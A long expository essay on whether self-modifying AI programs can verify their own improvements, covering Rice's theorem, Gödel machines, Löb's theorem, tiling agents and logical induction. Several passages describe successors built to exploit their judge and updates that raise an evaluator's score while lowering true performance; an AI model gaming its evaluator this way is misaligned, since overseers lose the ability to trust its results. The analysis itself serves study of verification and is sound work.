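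Some failures in Humanity's First Exam seem to have shared causes. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models, made by three companies, failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few problems. These models may have found that variant hard because they had learned from similar data.

The choice of tests also affects the general factor. Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies ask for a correct answer to a written question. If half of them had required physical tasks, such as folding laundry, the factor would probably have been weaker. Zhou and colleagues similarly object that a factor depends on which models and benchmarks are included in the analysis, and becomes outdated as new ones arrive. Their own scales don't depend on other models, because they use only one model's answers at a time, but people still had to decide which 18 demands to include.

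The general factor is a real pattern in how a particular population of models scored on particular tests, and it supports the view that our tasks have a lot in common. But it can't show whether ability is a property of the program alone, because every score depends on both the model and the test. The same scores could result from a single ability inside each model, from similarities among the tests, or from companies improving everything at once.

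One way to test whether abilities behave like a single quantity is to change one thing about a model and see which scores change. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high, its stricter score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions. Yet models that are good at one kind of question are usually good at the other, so the correlation across models must come largely from something other than effort, such as size or training data. A program that modifies itself changes a single model, so a strong general factor across released models does not guarantee that a change which improves its mathematical ability will also improve its visual ability.

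## Whether an algorithm can decide that a self-modification is an improvement

Benchmark scores give a program only indirect evidence about a new version of itself. Benchmarks would be unnecessary if an algorithm could read the new version's code and work out how it would behave in every situation. The mathematician Henry Rice published a proof in 1953 that no algorithm can do this for programs in general.

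### Rice's theorem

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) states Rice's theorem as the claim that no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, so two programs that add numbers by different methods share all their semantic properties. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Outputs 1 when given 0" is semantic and non-trivial, so no algorithm can check it for every program. "Has fewer than a hundred lines" isn't semantic, and an algorithm can check it by counting lines.

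The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could test for a property that some program G has and a program that never outputs anything lacks. (If the silent program has the property, we can test for its opposite instead.) To find out whether a machine M ever stops, we could write a program that runs M and then does whatever G would do with the input. If M stops, this program computes the same thing as G, so it has the property. If M never stops, the program is silent and lacks it. The test would therefore reveal whether M stops, which no algorithm can do for every M.

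Once we fix the current program and the score, scoring higher than the current program is also a property of a program. If the score depends only on behaviour, and some programs score higher than the current one while others don't, Rice's theorem applies, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has this property. The theorem doesn't show what a modification on which a given algorithm fails would look like, so it is worth constructing one.

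### A successor that waits for another machine

Take the coin game with the biased coins, where always guessing one head earns an average of $0.32 per round and always guessing two earns $0.64. The current program always guesses one. Given any machine M, we can write a successor that does two things in each round:

1. It simulates one more step of M.
2. It guesses one head if M is still running, and two heads if M has stopped.

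Suppose a successor program runs another program, M, one step per round. It plays like the current program until M stops, and then earns twice as much per round for ever. If M never stops, the successor and the current program play identically. The successor is therefore an improvement, measured by average winnings over an unlimited future, exactly when M stops. An algorithm that judged every modification correctly would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

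M can be an ordinary program that searches for a solution to a polynomial equation by trying whole numbers one after another, since no algorithm can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* derives Rice's theorem from this fact in a computer-checked proof.

The argument assumes that whoever judges the successor knows exactly how often each coin lands heads, so undecidability is a separate obstacle from rwallace's objection, which concerns facts about the world that are missing from the program. A single modification can face both. With fair coins, guessing two heads is worse than guessing one, so the successor would be worse than the current program if M stopped. Judging the successor therefore requires knowing both whether M stops and which coins are being used.

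The proof also assumes that the game never ends. If it ended after a thousand rounds, the judge could simulate M for a thousand steps and see what happened. The successor also needs unlimited memory, because M may use any amount of tape.

The measure also has to register gains however late they come. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, all the rounds after the first thousand make up only about 0.004% of the total, so a judge could simulate just the first thousand and know the successor's score almost exactly. The judge still couldn't always tell whether the successor was slightly better or no better at all, but that difference would rarely matter in practice. With the long-run average, approximation doesn't help, because the successor's score is either 0.32 or 0.64, and which one depends only on M.

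### Successors that consult their judge

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, reach the same conclusion with a successor that always stops. They give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when given 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. Take any judge that always answers yes or no, and write a new program that contains a copy of the judge. The new program runs this copy to check whether replacing the current program with the new one would be an improvement. If the answer is yes, the new program outputs 0 and scores no better than the current program. If the answer is no, it outputs 1 and scores higher, so the judge is wrong in both cases. The new program can refer to itself because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can obtain and use their own code.

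Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem. But they also consider an easier task, in which an algorithm receives a list of proposed modifications and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Even if the algorithm can read the code that generates the list, it still fails on some lists. In their example, the list has one new program followed by endless copies of the current one, and the new program outputs 0 if the algorithm picks it and 1 if it doesn't.

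Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a judge tossed coins and gave the right answer with probability at least two-thirds for every modification. Another algorithm could go through all the possible tosses, calculate the judge's probability of accepting, and accept the modification whenever this exceeded one half. That algorithm would never be wrong, but we already know that no such algorithm exists.

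I find nothing wrong with these proofs, and a computer has checked the ones about judging and searching.

For each judge, some modification defeats it, but an ordinary programmer or AI system might never propose that modification. Moser and colleagues see the program that consults its judge as a model of the familiar problem of an AI system learning to exploit whatever evaluates it. Hiding the judge from the system might prevent this, but it wouldn't make a perfect judge possible, because the successor that waits for M never consults a judge.

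### What an algorithm can still do

These results show that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every self-modification, whether it is an improvement. An algorithm can still avoid wrong answers by answering "improvement" only when it has a proof, and "unknown" otherwise. Logicians call such a method sound because everything it accepts is an improvement, and incomplete because it misses some improvements.

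For the successors that wait for M, an algorithm could run M and accept the successor if M stops. It would eventually accept every real improvement of this kind. A successor could instead guess two heads at first and go back to one head for good if M stops. This successor is an improvement exactly when M never stops. No sound method can accept every improvement of this second kind, however long it runs, because running the method alongside M would settle whether M stops. Any sound method misses infinitely many of them, because if it missed only finitely many, adding those to it as a list would give a sound method that missed none.

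This matters less than it might seem, because a self-modifying program chooses which modifications to consider. It can skip those it can't judge and write new code in a form that is easy to check. rwallace's indexing algorithm, which has a formal specification, is an example. The theorems don't show how much a program loses by being this cautious. The best improvements might be easy to prove or nearly impossible, and we can only find out which from experience with real programs.

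Soundness is also valuable in the long run. A judge that relies on statistical evidence and accepts 1% of harmful changes will let through about ten of the first thousand. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) analyses judges of this kind. If the judge tightens its standard fast enough to limit its total mistakes, it also rejects more and more good changes, until improvement nearly stops. A sound verifier avoids this trade-off and can keep accepting good changes at a steady rate.

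Some kinds of program are easy to compare exactly. Suppose a program and its environment each have a thousand possible internal states, and neither behaves randomly. Together they have a million combinations of states, so within about a million rounds they must return to an earlier combination, and from then on they repeat the same cycle for ever. Simulating that many rounds is enough to calculate the program's exact long-run average score.

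If the environment is known and finite and the number of rounds is fixed, an algorithm can also account for chance by averaging over every possible history. This can take an enormous amount of computation. Each round of the coin game has three possible results (no heads, one or two), so a hundred rounds have about 5 × 10^47 possible histories. A shortcut exists for a program that always makes the same guess, but not for every program. Similarly, a computer with one gigabyte of memory has a finite number of states, but that number is about 2 to the power of 8 billion.

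Moser and colleagues prove that guarantees are possible again if the judge limits how long each new version runs and considers only finitely many proposals, because it can then run every proposal and pick one that scores higher. But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. They construct a series of updates in which every step raises this score and lowers the true one. In the coin game, for instance, each new version might do better in the thousand rounds that the judge simulates and worse in all later rounds.

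Human engineers face the same limit. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues from physics that no physical device, including a quantum computer, can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. If so, no engineer could judge every modification correctly, whatever equipment they used. Engineers improve software anyway, so progress doesn't require judging every modification correctly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, and conclude that this limits recursive self-improvement without ruling it out.

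### Whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence

Fox's paper is mainly a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used Rice's theorem in 2021 to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox argues that intelligence lies in the program, since a machine without one would not act at all. This shows only that a program is necessary for intelligence, because a program with nothing to act on would not do anything intelligent either.

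Fox objects that Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, whereas intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each message, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent. Two programs can give the same answers, one in a second and the other in a year. If only the fast one is intelligent, then intelligence isn't a semantic property and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Fox concludes that no one has proved whether an algorithm could recognise intelligence.

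The reasoning is valid, but Fox offers the premise about speed only as a conjecture, and Legg and Hutter would reject it because Υ ignores computing time. Fox also accepts that a property can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable, but the paper's proof of this has a gap. The proof is about machines that have a given number of states and stop on every input. It assumes that if there were a suitable algorithm for each number of states, one algorithm would cover them all. But there might be a different algorithm for each number and no general way to find the right one.

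The point is correct, and a small change repairs the proof. Consider machines that have an even number of states and stop on every input. Adding an unused state to a machine with an odd number of states makes the number even without changing what the machine computes, so a test for this property would give us a test for stopping on every input. Stopping on every input is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no such test exists.

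Requirements about speed can be undecidable too. Suppose a program counts as fast if it answers every question of n letters within n seconds. For any program M, we can write another that, given a question of n letters, simulates M for n steps, answers at once if M is still running, and otherwise waits for 2n seconds. This second program is fast exactly when M never stops.

Fox's objection also doesn't affect the successor in the coin game. That successor simulates only one step of M per round, so it replies almost as quickly as the current program. Even if intelligence requires speed, no algorithm can judge all such successors correctly.

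### Whether safety survives a modification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a program known to be safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. A fixed rule turns each program into its successor. "Safe" can stand for any non-trivial semantic property.

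The central theorem is that, for certain rules for self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the modification preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof treats "keeps its status" as a property of the program's behaviour and applies Rice's theorem to it. This works only if the rule turns programs that behave alike into successors that also behave alike. Real programs usually modify themselves by editing code, and the same edit can break one program while leaving another with identical behaviour unharmed. The theorem therefore covers few of the ways programs actually change themselves.

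Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can answer the question even for programs already known to be safe. This doesn't follow, because the question could be hard for programs in general but easy for the safe ones. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule removes its outputs for every input except 0. No program is safe after that change, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right for every program that was safe before.

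A simple counterexample refutes the paper's further conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety. It uses the same definition of safety and a rule under which each new version first computes the old version's output for 0. If that output is 0, the new version gives no output for any input except 0. If it is any other number, the new version adds 1 to each of the old version's outputs. If the old version gives no output for 0, the new one never gets past this first step and outputs nothing. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem. But if the first version outputs 1 for every input, the next outputs 2, the one after that outputs 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that every version will always give an output.

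Another argument in the paper is that supervisors can't solve the problem, because a verifier that must finish in finite time can examine only finitely many of a program's outputs. A program could behave well on those and badly on the rest. This is a good objection to testing, but a verifier can also read the code. If a program's only instruction is to double a whole number and print the result, a verifier can prove that every output is even without running the program.

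Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle check everything about one fixed finite system. This could take an enormous amount of work, since even chess has about 10^44 positions. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no algorithm can check a safety property across all possible finite systems, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. An engineer approving an update for a particular computer doesn't need a guarantee that broad.

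### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Undecidability limits how well an algorithm can judge successors. A different argument is supposed to show that a program can't write a better successor in the first place. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong post, quotes it from the Twitter user @atroyn:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly.
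2. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it has a higher Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A program can't output another program with a higher Kolmogorov complexity than its own.
4. So a program can't output a more intelligent one.

The third step is nearly right. If a program P prints a successor Q, then the instruction "run P, then run whatever it prints" behaves just like Q. This instruction is only a fixed number of bits longer than P, so

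K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour, and c is the same for all programs. Over many generations the total increase stays small too, because of the logarithmic limit that Mahoney found.

The second step is wrong because, as explained in the post, a nearly ideal predictor can have a short program, whereas a bad predictor may need a long one to specify all its peculiar errors. One commenter imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position, initial velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program stores less and predicts better.

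Another commenter defends the argument by assuming that P is already the shortest program with its level of accuracy. A more accurate program would then have to be at least as complex as P. But the difference might be at most c bits, so there is still no contradiction. The people who write the first self-improving program are also unlikely to find the shortest one.

The mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar question in the 1940s. Zhang and colleagues recount that he thought machines below a certain size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build machines at least as complex as themselves. By complexity he meant the ability to do difficult things, not the length of a description, so his idea is compatible with the limit on K.

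Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* distinguishes these two meanings. Suppose a program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner may be very sophisticated, but its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds that of the simulating program by at most a small constant. Random changes to the winner would raise its complexity but probably make it worse. AlphaGo Zero is a real example. Days of practice against itself made it far better at Go, but added almost nothing to its Kolmogorov complexity if a formula supplied its random numbers.

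Yudkowsky also considers a more technical form of the argument. A program that solves the halting problem for all machines up to a certain size must itself have a complexity of at least about that size. High complexity is therefore necessary for this ability, but it is not sufficient, since a file of random bits has high complexity and no mathematical ability. So the result does not show that a program becomes better at mathematics by taking in complexity from outside.

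One important consequence of the limit on K is that a program without access to the results of a thousand coin tosses can't deduce them, and neither can any successor it writes. Nor can they deduce which coins are on the table or what users find intuitive, unless the program already has information that settles the matter. This supports rwallace's claim that some of the facts a program needs have to come from the world.

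The argument allows a program to improve by working out consequences of what it already knows, as a mathematician does with axioms, or by finding a faster way to reach the same answers. The program can also collect new data, which adds to its complexity from outside. The argument therefore excludes only a program that learns new facts about the world by thought alone, and rwallace's critics had agreed that an AI would learn from its surroundings.

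### Yampolskiy's survey of limits

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) collects these and many other objections to recursive self-improvement. He treats Rice's theorem as a problem for methods that search through arbitrary programs, and accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid it.

The survey also includes an attempted proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it rewrote itself and then solved the problem, the rewriting would count as part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But the proof works only by crediting the original program with everything its successors do. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky mocks this kind of reasoning as "Einstein's mother must have been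 one heck of a physicist". If a program that needs a century to solve a problem writes a successor that solves it in a day, that is an improvement, even if the original counts as able to solve the problem either way.

Self-understanding may be another obstacle. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and Yampolskiy suggests that a system may find itself harder to understand as it becomes more complex. The survey adds that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving none to store the results. This would be a problem for a program that had to simulate its entire memory at full speed. But Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code, on an idealised computer with as much memory as it needs. A program can also prove some facts about its code without simulating it, just as a verifier can prove that doubling an integer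 always gives an even number.

Other objections concern how far improvement can go. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to itself. It might become 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second, and soon no faster at all. Such limits count against an intelligence explosion, but they don't make the gains hard to recognise. If each version computes the same thing as the last, a program can identify an improvement by comparing their speeds.

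Errors are more of a problem for judging improvements. Yampolskiy warns that bugs that do no visible harm are hard to detect, may build up from one version to the next, and could eventually affect the part of the system that evaluates new versions. A sound verifier offers some protection if the program can't modify it without proof that the modified verifier is also sound.

Yampolskiy also claims that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain in one area brings a loss in another. This is too strong, since a program can sometimes become faster without changing any of its answers. But many changes involve trade-offs, and Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Even a device that solved the halting problem couldn't rank them until someone decided how much each game should count.

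## Whether a program can prove its own successor better

A program can avoid the undecidable cases by rewriting itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the best-known design for such a program, which can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One acts in the environment and can be any existing method, such as the counting guesser from the coin game. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine itself. It starts from six kinds of axiom, meaning statements that it uses without proof:

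- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Initial state axioms give the code that the machine starts with, including the proof searcher.
- Environment axioms limit how the environment can respond to what the machine does.
- Reward axioms give the value of particular inputs and the cost of computing and acting.
- Utility axioms state the goal, for example the highest expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.
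- General axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols.

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. These programs can add lines to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as quoting an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they can't write an invalid proof. The search is slow, though. With 32 possible instructions, a program ten instructions long gets only about one part in 10^15 of the search time. Schmidhuber still calls the search optimal in a limited sense, because this slowdown factor doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. The machine might also find a rewrite that makes its own searcher faster.

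Each of these programs can propose a rewrite. The machine carries it out only after finding a proof of this statement, for some particular time t:

expected utility if the machine switches at t > expected utility if it does not

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running its current code and looking for other rewrites, so the value of waiting already includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this. Whenever the machine switches, switching has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The theorem requires that the goal be expressible in the machine's formal language and that the axioms be consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction.

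The rewrite is therefore optimal only compared with waiting, and the new program may not be the best possible one. If the searcher is unlikely to find anything good, waiting is worth little and a modest rewrite can pass. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any rewrite will ever pass. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, and adds that people couldn't do much about them either. Engineers, however, adopt many changes they have tested but not proved.

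However, Schmidhuber has a good reason to prefer proof to testing. A machine with only one life can't try one plan for its whole life and then start again with another. It might be able to prove something about a plan in a small part of that time.

### The environment enters through the axioms

Suppose a Gödel machine always guesses one head in the coin game, and one of its axioms about the environment is that each coin lands heads four times in five. It can easily prove that it should switch to guessing two, so it rewrites itself. If the coins are actually fair, the proof is still valid, but the rewrite halves the machine's winnings.

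The axioms in this example are consistent, so they meet the theorem's conditions, but consistent axioms can be false. The theorem guarantees a real improvement only if the axioms are also true, at least in the respects the proof relies on, and nobody can establish that by inspecting the machine.

Schmidhuber allows for designers who don't know the environment exactly. The axioms might state only that it follows some computable rule. The machine could then learn more, because one of its instructions turns the current contents of its memory, including inputs, into a line of a proof. Suppose the axioms state that the two coins share the same bias and that every bias is equally likely. After ten rounds with 16 heads in 20 tosses, the machine can prove that in the next round, guessing two heads is worth about $0.60 and guessing one about $0.34.

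This proof depends on the tosses and on the axiom about how likely each bias is. That axiom plays the same role as AIXI's prior, so a dogmatic axiom could trap a Gödel machine as a dogmatic prior traps AIXI. A Gödel machine can sometimes recognise an improvement without running the new version, but the facts about the coins still have to come from its designers or its inputs, as rwallace's argument requires.

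What counts as an improvement also depends on the environment. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is an improvement by the machine's own measure, although its universal intelligence would presumably fall.

When Schmidhuber wrote, computers were poor at finding proofs without human help, which was a practical objection to his proposal. They are now much better at it, but improved proof search doesn't provide true axioms about the world.

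### Löb's theorem

To replace its proof searcher with a better one, a Gödel machine would have to prove that its successor, which also relies on proofs, is better. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult.

Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are strings of symbols, so we can number them as Turing numbered machines, and T can then express statements about its own proofs. For any statement P, Löb's theorem states:

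If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

The statement "if T proves P, then P" means only that T isn't wrong about P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only when it can also prove P. For example, a T that proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

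The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P."

1. Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, and these two facts together give P. So if T proves L, it proves P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. If T also proves "if T proves P, then P", it can combine the two and conclude "if T proves L, then P".
3. But this conclusion is L. T has therefore proved L, and by step 1 it proves P.

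### The obstacle for self-modifying programs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to self-modification in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced their draft paper, calls agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, because the pattern then repeats like tiles on a floor.

In their basic model, an agent takes an action only if its proof system T proves that the action achieves its goal. Imagine a program that controls the valve of a water tank and has the goal that the tank never overflows. It considers replacing itself with a successor that uses the same proof system but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor, it could reason as follows:

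1. The successor's code shows that it acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So, whatever the successor does, T proves that the action is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The program can prove the first two steps by reading the code. The third step needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" for actions that the program hasn't examined. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle only for actions that it can already prove safe, so the approval fails at the third step.

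The program could avoid this by finding a separate proof for everything the successor might do, but then there would be little point in building a successor that finds proofs faster. The failure is odd because the program has to reject a successor that uses the same standard of proof, even though it would take any of the successor's actions itself if it found the same proof.

The obstacle seems to affect Gödel machines too. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, because the expected utility of switching includes their effects. This is correct, but it makes the proof harder to find. One of Schmidhuber's examples of something easy to prove is that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time it takes to make the change. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they support are good, and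 to show this in general the machine would need the kind of principle that Löb's theorem rules out. Calculating guesses faster in the coin game doesn't raise this problem, because its value doesn't depend on later proofs.

### Partial solutions and their costs

The simplest solution is to give the program a stronger proof system than its successor. Let T1 consist of T0 and an extra axiom that everything T0 proves is true. A program that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T0, one that uses T2 can approve a successor that uses T1, and so on. But each successor has a weaker system, so a line that starts with T100 reaches T0 after a hundred replacements, and the last program can't approve a successor in this way.

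A cleverer construction gives a chain that never ends, provided standard set theory is consistent. System number n has the axiom that if none of the first n possible proofs derives a contradiction from set theory, then whatever system n + 1 proves safe is safe. Each program can check the first n proofs by computation and then approve a successor that uses the next system. However, the programs now depend on the consistency of set theory, a far stronger assumption than they need to run a water tank. None of them can prove that the chain will go on forever, and the axiom's only justification is that it avoids the obstacle.

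Another approach is for the program to prove only that the tank won't overflow during the next k steps, where k is any whole number. It then relies on its successor only for the k − 1 steps after its own. All the programs can use the same system, because each relies on the next for fewer steps. However, the proof covers any fixed number of steps but not the whole future, so the method suits only goals that can be counted down in this way.

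Others have tried changing the logic. *Tiling Agents*, on the Alignment Forum, explores paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make every statement provable. The proposal is preliminary, and it needs an extra condition to stop agents from taking actions they can prove won't achieve their goal.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded their own solutions as partial, and considered probability a deeper problem than Löb's theorem. A logical proof remains valid whatever else one learns, so a program can let an unreliable part of itself suggest actions and check only the proofs that come with them. But new evidence can reverse a probabilistic conclusion, so the unreliable part could mislead the program by leaving evidence out. If it reported only the coin tosses that landed heads, every report would be true, but a guess that two tosses both landed heads would seem much more likely to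 be right than it is.

They also left open what to do when computing power is limited. An agent can't always find the best action, but if it accepts anything above some threshold, it may approve a successor much worse than one it could have built.

### Proof or statistical confidence

In the discussion below *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a graduate student in machine learning doubted that an AI needs to, or could, prove that its modifications are safe. Learning algorithms already modify themselves all the time without such proofs, and statistical methods can show that the chance of failure is very small.

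The post had already answered that it depends on what a modification might damage. Average scores on test problems are unsuitable when a mistake could be catastrophic, such as a mistake in the code that represents the program's goals. Later versions might then pursue the wrong goals and have no reason to correct the mistake.

Small risks also add up. If a program makes a billion modifications, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, we should expect about a thousand catastrophes. If it instead justifies every modification with a proof from the same axioms, and the only risk is a 1% chance that those axioms are false, the total risk is 1% however many modifications it makes. It would be very hard to match this by testing. To be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in a billion cases, one would need about three billion trials without a failure, and the trials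 would have to resemble the cases that come up later.

The critics had two good responses. The first is that the risk could shrink with each modification. If it is 1% for the first, 0.1% for the second, 0.01% for the third and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.1%. The second uses a martingale, a kind of random process. Suppose we score the program's condition from 0 to 1, where 0 means a failure from which it can't recover. If no modification lowers the expected score, a program that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even though each modification carries some risk.

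These responses show that a lasting guarantee doesn't require certainty at every step. But another participant pointed out that the martingale mostly restates what we want. Someone still has to show that a modification doesn't lower the expected score, and the score depends on how the program will behave in the world.

The case for proof is therefore strongest for a narrow class of modifications. The post limits it to certain changes at certain stages of development, and notes that early self-modification would happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than most environments. A program might well prove that a change preserves its goals, but that proof would not show that the change makes it better at achieving them.

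### Alexander's measure of a knowing agent

Samuel Alexander argues that a designer can't normally create anything more intelligent than itself. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, he imagines an agent in an empty room that receives no observations or rewards and only lists the mathematical facts it knows, forever. This is an extreme version of the idea that intelligence is an intrinsic property, because the measure involves no environments.

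The measure uses ordinals, which include the whole numbers and continue past them. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Some programs are codes for ordinals. A program that prints nothing is a code for 0. A program that prints only codes is a code for the smallest ordinal greater than all those it prints. So a program that prints a code for 0 and then stops is a code for 1, and a program that prints codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever is a code for ω.

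Alexander defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose codes the agent knows to be codes of ordinals. Alexander chose this measure because every method of writing such codes eventually reaches ordinals it can't express, and going further takes pattern recognition, generalisation and creativity.

Alexander proved that if agent A knows agent B's source code, and knows that everything B knows is true, then A is more intelligent than B. In the proof, A can write a program that prints every ordinal code that B recognises. Since A knows that B makes no mistakes, A knows that this program prints only ordinal codes and is therefore an ordinal code itself. It stands for an ordinal greater than all of B's, so A scores higher.

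A designer presumably knows the code of the successor it writes, and wants the successor to hold no false mathematical beliefs. If the designer knows that the successor holds none, the successor must be less intelligent than the designer. A series of such designs must end, because each has a lower ordinal as its level of intelligence and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, the first step down from ω leads to a finite number. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, though the result may not rule one out.

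This resembles the line of programs with ever weaker proof systems, but it is also compatible with the endless chain of systems. Alexander's designers must know that their successors are right about every statement in a language that includes claims about ordinals, while the programs in the chain need to rely on each other only for simpler claims, such as that a tank won't overflow.

Alexander's result needs strong idealisations:

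- Each agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and is never wrong.
- A Turing machine could list everything that the agent knows.
- The agents have unlimited time and learn nothing new from outside.
- They know a basic fact about codes, that a program which prints only codes is itself a code.

A measure that allows programs unlimited time leaves out much of what engineers mean by improvement. A successor that worked out in a second what would take its designer a century would score no higher than its designer.

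Designers can also want a successor to be truthful without knowing that it is. The developers of a language model can read every number in the network, but they can't prove that everything it says about mathematics is true. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and it gives no reason to think they can't build something more intelligent than themselves. Alexander mentions another exception, in which two designers each write half of the successor's code and keep that half secret from the other.

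A successor might also learn from the world after its creation. Alexander responds by telling the designer everything the successor has observed so far, and then comparing the two. But this improves the designer before the comparison, so a successor that has learned from the world might still be more intelligent than the designer was when it wrote the code.

### Self-trust without certainty

Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove for certain. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

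One result of this kind comes from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Logical inductors have a property called self-trust. If a logical inductor assumes that it will later give some statement a probability above 95%, then under that assumption it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%. It can therefore rely on its later conclusions without knowing what they will be, which the program with the water tank could not do. But the property holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical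 inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Self-trust also covers only beliefs, so it doesn't by itself show that a successor will act well.

Demski and colleagues address actions directly. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

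In the simplest case, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. The theorem assumes that success depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equivalent plan without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent leaves no decisions to a later version of itself, and so never has to trust one.

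Proving that a successor is better is harder for an agent that chooses one response at a time, because such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before it makes the second. It gets $10 if both choices are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, red has the higher expected payoff. It might then gain by rewriting itself to choose green both times.

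If they exclude such problems, and let each self-modification change only one response, Demski and colleagues can show that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent must estimate the value of its best later action at least as highly as if it knew which action that was, though it doesn't need to know exactly what it will do. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their results as sketches, and say that theorems of this kind are a long way from yielding practical advice.

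These theorems show when an agent has no reason to modify itself, not that a modified agent would be better. In the simplest case, a rewrite that made the agent faster without changing its actions would not raise its expected reward, just as it would not raise Υ. The agent also calculates expected rewards from its own beliefs about the world, which can be false, as a Gödel machine's axioms can.

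## Whether testing can establish what proof cannot

A program that can't prove its successor is better can still build the successor and test it. rwallace objected that version N+1 mainly has to be good at creating version N+2, so a test of one version would also have to cover the next, and so on without end.

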